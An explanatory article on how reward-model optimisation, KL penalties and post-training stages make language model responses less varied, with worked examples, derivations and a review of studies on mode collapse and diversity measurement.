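# Reward-model optimisation and the homogenisation of language model response style

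## How language models are trained against a reward, and how variety is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and generates a reply byRepeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained a second time to act as assistants. Much of this second training uses a reward. An evaluator, either a person or a model used in place of people, scores or ranks answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Assistants trained this way tend to give less varied answers than the models they started from, and assistants from competing companies can sound alike. Researchers call this homogenisation, and disagree about how much of it the reward causes and whether the lost variety was worth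 keeping.

The request "Write a metaphor about time" will serve as an example throughout. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave it to 25 models, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The request has many good answers and no single correct one, so it is suitable for checking whether models' responses have lost variety.

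### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The training signal is the word that actually came next. Few of the people who wrote the text had a chatbot in mind, and the resulting base model may not answer a request at all. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and might continue by asking for the capital of Germany. Similarly, a base model could follow "Write a metaphor about time" with "Write a simile about love", as on a school worksheet.

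Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests paired with example answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-word objective as in pretraining. Training on the example "Time is a river" makes "river" slightly more probable after "Time is a", but the example contains no information about whether "Time is a pickpocket" would have been as good. The training signal comes from whoever wrote the examples, and the mix of writers has changed over the years. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 examples, written mainly by humans, while the open Tülu 3 recipe (2024) used about a million, most of which, Lambert reports, came from other language models such as GPT-4o.

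The developer next collects preferences by taking two answers to one request, say the river and the pickpocket, and having an evaluator pick the better one. Early projects hired people to do this, but for most of the popular open datasets today, a strong language model judges the answers. Some preference data is made without judging each pair. For Olmo 3, an open model family, the developers took the preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model.

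A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a request and an answer together. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

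P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 0.5, A wins about 62% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the difference matters, since adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the probabilities. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Suppose 62 of 100 evaluators prefer the river and 38 prefer the pickpocket. The reward model can represent that split by giving the river a reward 0.5 higher, but it can't represent that two groups of people want different things.

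In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for people, so developers also charge the model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reward training, usually straight after SFT. The quantity to maximise is:

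average reward − beta × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under that model divided by its probability under the reference model. Beta sets the weight of the penalty.

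Suppose the reference model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, the trained model does so in 90%, and the remaining answers keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence is then about 0.23. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) used a beta of 0.05, which would make the penalty about 0.011. If river answers score 0.5 higher than the others, a gap that corresponds to a 62 to 38 preference, the same shift raises the average reward by 0.15, about thirteen times the penalty. The exact solution for the best trade-off between reward and penalty reweights the reference model's answers by their reward.

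Direct preference optimisation (DPO) targets the same objective without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces r with beta × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model). The developer then trains the model directly on the pairs, widening the gap in this quantity between the chosen and rejected answers. The preference judgements come from the same sources as for a reward model, but in the standard version the model writes no new answers during training. Lambert reports that, as a side effect, the probability of both answers often falls, with a larger fall for the rejected one, and that it is unclear which other answers become more likely.

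The newest common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker determines the reward. The checker might compare the model's sum of the primes below 20 with the correct answer, 77, or run the model's code against unit tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. No checker can grade a metaphor, so this stage never rewards our request directly, but it does change the model that will answer it. Developers often drop the KL penalty here because a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the training of the Think version of Olmo 3, which went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR with no KL penalty. Other recipes mix the two kinds of reward. For example, the final round of training for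 DeepSeek's R1 combined checkable problems with reward models for general requests.

### Style, content and kinds of sameness

An answer's content is what it conveys, and its response style is how it conveys it, including length, layout, vocabulary, tone, and habits of opening and closing. "Time is a river" and "Hours slip past like water" have much the same content in different words. Answers with different content can also share a style. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a pickpocket, but both could present the metaphor in bold and follow it with one sentence of explanation.

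Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, provided a way to test the distinction between varied wording and varied meaning. They asked crowdworkers to write sets of replies to one question. The wording varied in every set, but the meaning varied only in some. One set of replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull", and all five replies mean that nothing happened. Another set ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" Human raters told the two kinds of set apart far better than any automatic measure did.

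Within-model repetition means that one model gives similar answers when asked the same thing many times. Between-model convergence means that different models give similar answers to one another. Either can occur without the other. If one company's model always chose the river metaphor and a rival's always chose the weaver, each model would repeat itself, but a user who consulted both would get two ideas. If both models drew on the same hundred metaphors in the same proportions, neither would repeat itself much, but using the second model would add no variety. Kirk and colleagues also measure similarity across different requests, which detects whether a model writes a metaphor, a recipe and a condolence letter in the same style. The extreme case, where a model's answers concentrate on one or a few possibilities although many good ones exist, is usually called mode collapse.

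Confusing these cases can produce contradictory findings from the same data. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, report that models' responses are similar in meaning but different in form, and that the most popular kind of measure hides this difference.

### Measuring variety

The oldest approach to measuring variety calculates the share of word sequences that are distinct. "Time is a river" and "Time is a pickpocket" contain six two-word sequences in total, of which four are distinct, so they score 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Hours slip past like water" contain seven, all distinct, so they score 1. The second pair scores higher even though it expresses one idea in two ways, while the first pair expresses two separate ideas. The score also falls as texts get longer, because long texts reuse common phrases. Researchers now mostly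 use a version that corrects for length and averages over sequences of one to five words.

The count tracks variety in meaning poorly. Stasaski and Hearst (2022) collect figures in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* for dialogue replies whose writers had deliberately varied the meaning. The count's rank correlation with the intended level of variety was 0.34, against 0.63 for human raters. The count and variety in meaning can even move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the corrected count rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the post-trained Think model, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

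That second measure uses embedding similarity. An embedding model converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers or more, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine between two lists is near 1 when the texts are close in meaning. Researchers score a set of answers by averaging the cosine over every pair, which for 50 answers means 1,225 pairs. The result means little without a baseline, the similarity expected without the effect under study. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that two answers to the same request score around 0.7 even when they offer different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Researchers disagree about which of these baselines is right.

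An average also hides how the items in a set are distributed. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, separate three meanings of "diverse": how many kinds of item there are, how evenly the items are spread over the kinds, and how far apart the kinds are. They tested 21 measures on collections in which they changed one of these at a time. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used of the 21, did worse than several alternatives on all three, and they advise against it. Its results also changed with the embedding model. Their test sets were 10,000 Wikipedia sentences sorted by topic, which are very different from 50 metaphors about time, so the ranking may not carry over exactly. Still, much of the evidence on homogenisation consists of such averages.

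The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), is a more natural measure of variety because it gives the effective number of different answers in a set. To compute it, one fills a table with the similarity of every pair of answers, divides it by the number of answers, and finds its eigenvalues (numbers that describe how the table's content spreads over independent directions). The score is e raised to the entropy of these eigenvalues. For sixteen answers, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 16 if they are wholly dissimilar. If similarity is 1 between answers with the same metaphor and 0 otherwise, eight rivers and eight pickpockets score 2, while fifteen rivers and one pickpocket score about 1.26. The score also rises in proportion to the number of equally common metaphors. Going from four to eight doubles it, but raises the average difference between answers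 only from 0.75 to about 0.88.

The score is only as reliable as the embedding model used to fill in the similarity table. Real embeddings can give two quite different metaphors a similarity of 0.7, and the score then counts them as about 1.5 answers. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided embeddings by labelling the ideas in 750 answers from 15 models and computing an effective number from the labels. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the effective number of metaphors was 6.23. However, 132 of the answers listed several metaphors. Among the answers that used only one, the effective number was 1.86.

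Natural-language-inference scores measure disagreement between responses. A classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst score each contradiction +1, each entailment −1 and each neutral pair 0, then add the scores. Two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment therefore total 1. "Time heals every wound" and "Time heals nothing" contradict each other, so the pair would raise the total. The river and pickpocket metaphors are unrelated, so they add nothing, and a set of fifty original metaphors could score close to zero. Counting neutral pairs as diverse doesn't solve the problem. In Stasaski and Hearst's tests, it lowered the correlation with intended variety of meaning from 0.59 to 0.24. The method is better suited to questions on which people take sides than to creative writing.

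Most of these tools work poorly on long answers. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences when they tried their measures on general instruction-following, and suspected this was because the measures suit replies of about a sentence. None of the four tools measures the quality of an answer either. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that a random collection of sentences looks diverse in both form and content, and concludes that diversity should always be judged together with quality. This matters especially in comparisons with base models. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then drifted into online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Most of these tools count such digressions as variety.

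## The view that optimising a reward narrows what a model says

Some researchers argue that optimising a reward would narrow a model's answers even if the evaluator were perfect, because a narrow set of answers scores best on the training objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue this for training with a KL penalty, and Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, for training without one. Flawed evaluators are another obvious possible cause of the loss of variety, since raters make mistakes and models learn to exploit reward models. If these researchers are right, though, better raters and better reward models won't be enough to restore variety.

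### Deriving the optimum

Reward training with a KL penalty has an exact best solution, and finding it takes only a few lines. Write q(y) for the probability of an answer y under the reference model, p(y) for its probability under the trained model, and r(y) for its reward. The quantity to maximise is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of

r(y) − beta × log(p(y) / q(y))

Since r(y) equals beta × log(exp(r(y)/beta)), the two terms combine into one:

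−beta × log(p(y) / (q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta)))

The values of q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) need not add up to 1, so they don't yet form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives one that does:

p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

The objective is then beta × log Z − beta × KL(p ‖ p\*). Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and beta. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the trained model is p\*, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/beta).

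Z cancels out of any comparison between two answers, A and B:

p\*(A) / p\*(B) = q(A) / q(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / beta)

The odds of one response over another depend exponentially on the gap in their rewards divided by beta, which is usually well below 1. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that reward training amounts to copying a target distribution, p\*. A better algorithm or a longer run only brings the model closer to p\*, so if p\* contains little variety, training the model well reduces its variety.

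### From a mild preference to near-certainty

Suppose the reference model answers "Write a metaphor about time" by comparing time to a river in 60% of responses and to a pickpocket in 40%. Suppose evaluators prefer the river 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. At a beta of 0.1, training multiplies the river's odds of 1.5 by e^5, giving odds of about 223 to 1, so the trained model offers the river about 99.6% of the time. At a beta of 1, the multiplier is e^0.5, and the trained model offers the river about 71% of the time.

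In this example, the reward model captures the evaluators' split correctly and the training algorithm finds the exact optimum. Yet at a beta of 0.1, the answer that won 38% of the comparisons falls from 40% of the model's output to about 0.4%.

If the reference model had started at 50/50, the optimum at a beta of 1 would be 62/38, matching the evaluators' split, because the Bradley–Terry formula and the formula for p\* would then be the same. Any lower beta makes the majority among answers larger than the majority among evaluators. The table gives the river's final share for several levels of agreement, always starting from 60%.

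| How often evaluators prefer the river | beta = 1 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 51% | 61% | 69% | 77% |
| 55% | 65% | 92% | 98.8% |
| 62% | 71% | 99.6% | 99.997% |

The last column uses the beta from Kirk and colleagues, but much lower values are also used. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Beta values are only comparable if the rewards are on the same scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

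The same thing happens with longer lists. Suppose ten metaphors are equally common in the reference model, and each has a reward 0.1 higher than the next, so that evaluators prefer it to the next 52.5% of the time. At a beta of 1, the effective number of metaphors at the optimum is still about 9.6. It falls to about 2.8 at a beta of 0.1, where the highest-reward metaphor appears in 63% of answers, and to about 1.6 at a beta of 0.05.

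Beta can also determine which answer is more likely. If evaluators had preferred the pickpocket by the same margin, the river's higher starting probability and the pickpocket's higher reward would cancel out at a beta of about 1.23. Above that value the river would stay ahead, though never by more than its original 60/40. Below it the pickpocket would lead, with about 64% at a beta of 0.5 and 99% at 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on an artificial vocabulary of 100 tokens, in which one group had a reward of 0.75 and was common in the reference distribution, and another had a reward of 1 and was rarer. By the formula, the preference should switch at a beta of 0.132, and in their runs it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

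### The objection that no answer disappears

The formula for p\* can also support the opposite conclusion. An exponential is never zero, so any answer that was possible under the reference model is still possible at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which concerns reward models that grade the steps of a solution, proves this formally and states as a corollary that a model trained with a KL penalty "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

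The proof is correct, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero. In the river example, the pickpocket metaphor still has a probability of about 0.45% at a beta of 0.1, so someone who asked for a metaphor 50 times would have roughly an 80% chance of never seeing it. At a beta of 0.05, an even chance of seeing it once would take about 23,000 requests. A user would reasonably call both models collapsed. The objection does establish that the optimum erases no answer completely, which matters for anyone hoping to recover the rare ones later.

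A better version of the objection is that developers can choose a higher beta. The table shows that this works in principle, but a small advantage in reward can outweigh the penalty. Making a single answer certain incurs a penalty of beta × log(1/q), where q is that answer's probability under the reference model. For the river, the penalty is 0.51 × beta, or about 0.026 units of reward at a beta of 0.05. At the same beta, the penalty is only about 0.69 even for an answer that the reference model gives once in a million tries. If the answer's reward exceeds the reference model's average by more than the penalty, a model that gives only that answer scores better on the objective than an unchanged model does.

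Setting a budget for the divergence, instead of a fixed beta, has the same weakness. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* recounts that the first project to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL and let a controller adjust beta, by at most 2% per step, to stay near it. Total collapse onto the river uses only 0.51 of such a budget. The budget limits how far the model moves from the reference model, and a model that already favours one answer doesn't have to move far to give only that answer.

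### Equally good answers

If evaluators have no preference, so that the river and the pickpocket have equal rewards, the exponential terms cancel and the split stays at 60/40 for every value of beta. The penalty preserves the existing variety, but training does not make a good answer more common if it started out rare.

Verifiable-reward training normally gives every correct answer the same reward. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a familiar method in 48% of its attempts, solves it by an unusual but valid method in 2%, and fails in the other 50%. Training at a low beta removes the wrong attempts and scales up the rest proportionally, so the familiar method rises to 96% and the unusual one to 4%. Accuracy doubles, but the familiar method is still 24 times as common as the unusual one, and lowering beta further wouldn't change that ratio.

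GX-Chen and colleagues tried a very small version of this with Qwen2.5-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model. They asked it for a random integer that was either 1 or 2 and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of beta and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

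The result supports the general view, but the formula doesn't fully explain it. When the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the starting ratio between the two numbers, so a run that drops one of them is more concentrated than the optimum. Something in training must have added to the concentration, and the analysis by Sinha and colleagues suggests a possible cause.

### A preference for familiar text

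Exact ties may also be rare in practice, because people tend to like text that feels familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology that repeated exposure makes people like things more, and that easily processed statements seem truer and better. They model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + alpha × log q(y) + noise

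where alpha is the strength of the bias and the noise is the same for every answer to a request. The reference probability q(y) stands in for familiarity, since a model trained on a vast amount of text finds conventional wording more probable. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p\*(y) proportional to q(y)^(1 + alpha/beta) × exp(true quality/beta)

Any positive alpha makes the exponent greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution just as lowering the sampling temperature does. If alpha/beta is 4 and the two metaphors are equally good, the odds of the river metaphor rise from 1.5 to 1.5^5, or about 7.6, and the 60/40 split becomes about 88/12. Among equally good answers, the bias always favours the one that was already more common.

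Evaluators prefer familiar answers, so a reward model that reproduces this typicality bias reflects their preferences accurately. Collecting more of the same judgements therefore doesn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that even a perfectly estimated reward can have typicality bias, and that the effect persists as the preference data grow.

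To estimate alpha, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model and found that the more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful, with an alpha of 0.57 for Llama and 0.65 for GLM (standard errors of about 0.07). An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of alpha fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

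They also ran a broader check with five base models and four preference datasets. The base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the check doesn't hold quality constant and good answers may be more probable anyway. GPT-4 also made the judgements in one of the datasets, so not all of the bias was human.

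The main estimate has a similar limitation. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing is probably also more predictable. Some of the regression's estimated bias may therefore be a preference for better writing.

The units also don't match. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates alpha from the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), but the formula for the optimum uses the log probability of the whole answer. For 100-token answers, an alpha of 0.57 on the per-token scale is only 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale. At a beta of 0.05, the exponent would then be about 1.11, and a 60/40 split would become 61/39. Reaching the example's 88/12 split would take a beta of about 0.0014. That is close to the value GX-Chen and colleagues call common, so strong sharpening is possible. The published alpha is evidence that the bias exists, but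 it doesn't show that strong sharpening happens at every setting, because the size of the effect depends heavily on beta and answer length.

### Reversing the penalty

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and some researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction normally used. The standard penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, so an answer that the model has stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it becomes very large if the trained model almost never gives an answer that the reference model gives often. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering".

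GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks. The curve can either sit on one peak or stretch over both, depending on the direction of the divergence. A language model, however, is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so it can match a two-peaked target under either direction. Whether the target has two peaks matters more than the direction of the divergence.

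Reversing the penalty also changes the target. The optimum is no longer an exponential but

beta × q(y) / (L − r(y))

where L is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the river example, with a reward gap of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, the river ends at about 93% instead of 99.6%. At a beta of 0.05 it ends at about 96%, and at 0.001 at about 99.9%. With equal rewards the split again stays at 60/40, so the forward penalty does no more than the reverse one to help a rare good answer.

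Reversing the KL penalty does make some difference. The less-preferred answer's share of the output shrinks roughly in proportion to beta rather than exponentially, and is 7% rather than 0.4%. But at low beta, both penalties lead to a single dominant answer. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of the reversed objective isn't the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target, so it isn't guaranteed to inherit the "mass covering" behaviour.

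Other researchers still put more weight on the direction of the KL divergence. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises a reverse KL to its target, which leads the model to concentrate on some high-probability regions of that target. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a different divergence to counter the loss of diversity in verifiable-reward training. On mathematics and database-query problems, it reports improvements both in single-attempt accuracy and in the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

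Part of this dispute seems to be about how close real training gets to its optimum. If a model reaches p\*, only the shape of p\* matters, but if training stops early, the path matters too, and one divergence may preserve more answers along the way. On that reading, the results of Li and colleagues are compatible with GX-Chen's mathematics, although they suggest that the direction of the divergence matters in practice.

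### Training without a penalty

Without the KL penalty, which developers often drop when rewards are verifiable, training maximises only the average reward. Putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer is then optimal. If several answers tie for the highest score, any split of probability between them is equally good, but Sinha and colleagues argue that training will still favour one.

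They analyse an idealised model that picks directly among a set of outcomes and improves by small, exact steps up the gradient of the average reward. An outcome's advantage, a, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. For any two outcomes i and j, the log of their odds changes at the rate

p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its current probability. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger push, becomes more common still, and then gets an even larger push.

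Suppose a model answers with the river metaphor 48% of the time and the pickpocket metaphor 32%, and ignores the request in the remaining 20%. Either metaphor gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each metaphor has an advantage of 0.2. The push on each metaphor is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096 for the river and 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.064 for the pickpocket. The river therefore becomes more likely relative to the pickpocket, even though their rewards are equal. If one treats failure as a single outcome and keeps applying the equation, the river's share of the successful answers rises from 60% to about 75% by the time failures have fallen to 1%, and to about 87% when they reach 0.1%.

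Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable. The example suggests that it can also be slow, because the advantages shrink as failures become rarer. Cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as long as reaching 1% did. If every outcome has the same reward from the start, all the advantages are zero and exact training changes nothing. Real training uses random samples, so chance can still favour one outcome, which may be why some of GX-Chen's runs lost one of their two numbers.

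The authors also state that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective is still the average reward. But adding a penalty changes the objective, and the optimum derived earlier for that penalised objective keeps equally good answers at their starting ratio. The argument that collapse is inevitable therefore applies only to training without a penalty. With a penalty, the feedback loop is counteracted, and the outcome depends on beta and the details of the run.

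In one of their experiments, a program moves through a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards, but 35 paths lead to endpoint A and only 7 to endpoint B. They trained it with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each attempt with others in the same group, and added a bonus for randomness. By the end, almost all of the program's attempts went to A, even though it had found both endpoints early on, which rules out a failure to discover B. When they divided each reward by how often its endpoint had occurred, the program kept reaching both, which points to the effect of frequency. The metaphors may behave similarly, since an idea that can be phrased in many ways can earn a reward in more ways than one that works in a single phrasing.

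### The early experiment on summaries

Kirk and colleagues measured how reward training affects variety before these analyses appeared. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, and compared three ways of producing a summary. The first was SFT on about 120,000 posts with human summaries. The second, best-of-16, drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The third was RLHF with the same reward model, which they trained on about 64,000 human comparisons.

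They measured diversity in two ways. Per-input diversity compares 16 summaries of the same post and averages the result over 500 posts, which captures how much a model repeats itself when given the same post. Across-input diversity compares summaries of different posts, using one summary from each.

RLHF sharply reduced per-input diversity. The paper gives exact figures for parallel experiments on OPT, another family of open models. The largest model tested in those experiments had 6.7 billion parameters.

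| Measure (higher means more varied) | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, corrected for length | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning (1 − average cosine) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A difference in meaning of 0.06 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.94, so the 16 summaries of a post were nearly identical in meaning. The loss of diversity appeared at all five OPT sizes, from 125 million parameters upwards. It came with a gain in quality. For LLaMA, GPT-4 as judge preferred the RLHF summaries to the SFT ones and rated the best-of-16 summaries higher still.

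The experiment is strong evidence that RLHF makes a model's responses to the same request more alike, but only slight evidence that it imposes one style across different requests. With LLaMA, RLHF summaries of different posts were slightly more alike than SFT summaries, which Kirk and colleagues described as the first rigorous demonstration of this kind of mode collapse. In the OPT models, the gap in diversity of meaning between RLHF and SFT summaries was 0.10 at the smallest size but had vanished at the largest.

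Best-of-16 should help to separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. Its summaries of different posts were about as varied as the SFT model's, which suggests that the reward model alone didn't cause LLaMA's small loss of diversity across inputs. The large loss was in diversity per input, but the paper doesn't report that measure for best-of-16. In theory, selection alone should also make answers to the same input less varied. If the river always outscores the pickpocket and appears in 60% of samples before selection, best-of-16 returns the pickpocket only when it appears in all 16 samples, which happens about four times in ten million.

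When Kirk and colleagues repeated the LLaMA training with betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, per-input diversity fell as beta rose, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. In theory it should have risen, because a higher beta pulls the optimum towards the SFT model, which was far more varied. The quality of the summaries generally fell too. The models trained with a strong penalty were therefore probably not at the optimum, and the formula for p\* can't by itself account for the variety they lost.

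Later work has given the experiment a theoretical basis but has also limited how far its result generalises. Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so they measured only what RLHF added. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT can leave a model either too uniform or too varied relative to its target, depending on the model and the dataset, so the size of the drop from SFT to RLHF may differ between training recipes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which models give repetitive answers when sampled many times, and attributes it to instruction-following post-training, which is a broader cause than the reward.

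The drop can also be far smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model, using two standard algorithms, and tested it on creative questions. The difference in meaning between answers fell only from 0.220 to about 0.193. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, changes well within the margin of error. Variety in word sequences increased. The different task and starting model may explain some of the contrast with the Reddit summaries. The runs may also have ended far from the optimum, since the formula for p\* gives the end point of training but not how fast a model approaches it.

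## The view that sameness starts before reward training

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early account of mode collapse in language models, attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to RLHF, although OpenAI had trained the model another way. The forum post, by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who writes as janus, compared text-davinci-002, which was tuned to follow instructions, with an older OpenAI base model called davinci. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered that there was no one answer, often giving each successive token a probability above 99%. If janus rewrote part of the answer and let the model continue, the text usually returned to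 almost the same final sentence.

The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Janus then heard from "multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, cut those words from the title and put a correction at the top. A commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that OpenAI later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model-written answers that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

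The correction doesn't rule out evaluators as a cause. Keeping only top-rated answers selects among outputs, much as best-of-16 sampling does, so people's preferences shaped the data even though training used no reward. When another commenter asked which models had written the rated answers, Jan Leike of OpenAI replied that it was a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up their tendencies.

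*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up also from Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 didn't recur, and across four random-number prompts the base model wasn't consistently more varied than the tuned ones. Commenters pointed out that both tuned models came from a base model called code-davinci-002, so janus's comparison with davinci had mixed the effect of tuning with a difference between base models. One commenter also objected to measuring variety one token at a time, because a model could have many likely options for each next word and still end every story at a wedding party. The same commenter found the poems of text-davinci-003 much more alike than those of text-davinci-002, so random numbers may be a poor guide to creative writing.

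### Similarity after each stage

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) re-examined the question in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* using Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, whose developers publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage of post-training. They sampled 50 answers from each checkpoint to each of 100 open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection. The table gives the average embedding similarity between answers to the same request.

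| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

All four models averaged above 0.7 after SFT, before any preference training, and Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest. They conclude that convergence either comes from SFT or is already present in the base model.

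The table is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. It has no column for the base models, which need special prompts to answer at all, so it can't show how much similarity SFT added. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that even answers with different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7. Above that floor, Tülu 3 8B has almost no excess similarity after SFT (0.006) and about 0.10 after DPO, which would make preference training responsible for nearly all of it. For Olmo 3 7B, the excess is 0.09 after SFT and 0.13 at the end of training, so about two thirds of it was already present after SFT. Even without a floor, DPO reduced the average distance between Tülu 3 8B's answers by a third, from 0.294 to 0.198.

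When requests were ranked by how uniform their answers were, the order was nearly the same after SFT, DPO and RLVR, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. This fits the idea that later stages strengthen an existing pattern. However, some requests leave less room for variety than others. One of the 100 asks for a sentence whose last word is "apple", and answers to it would probably be similar after any kind of training.

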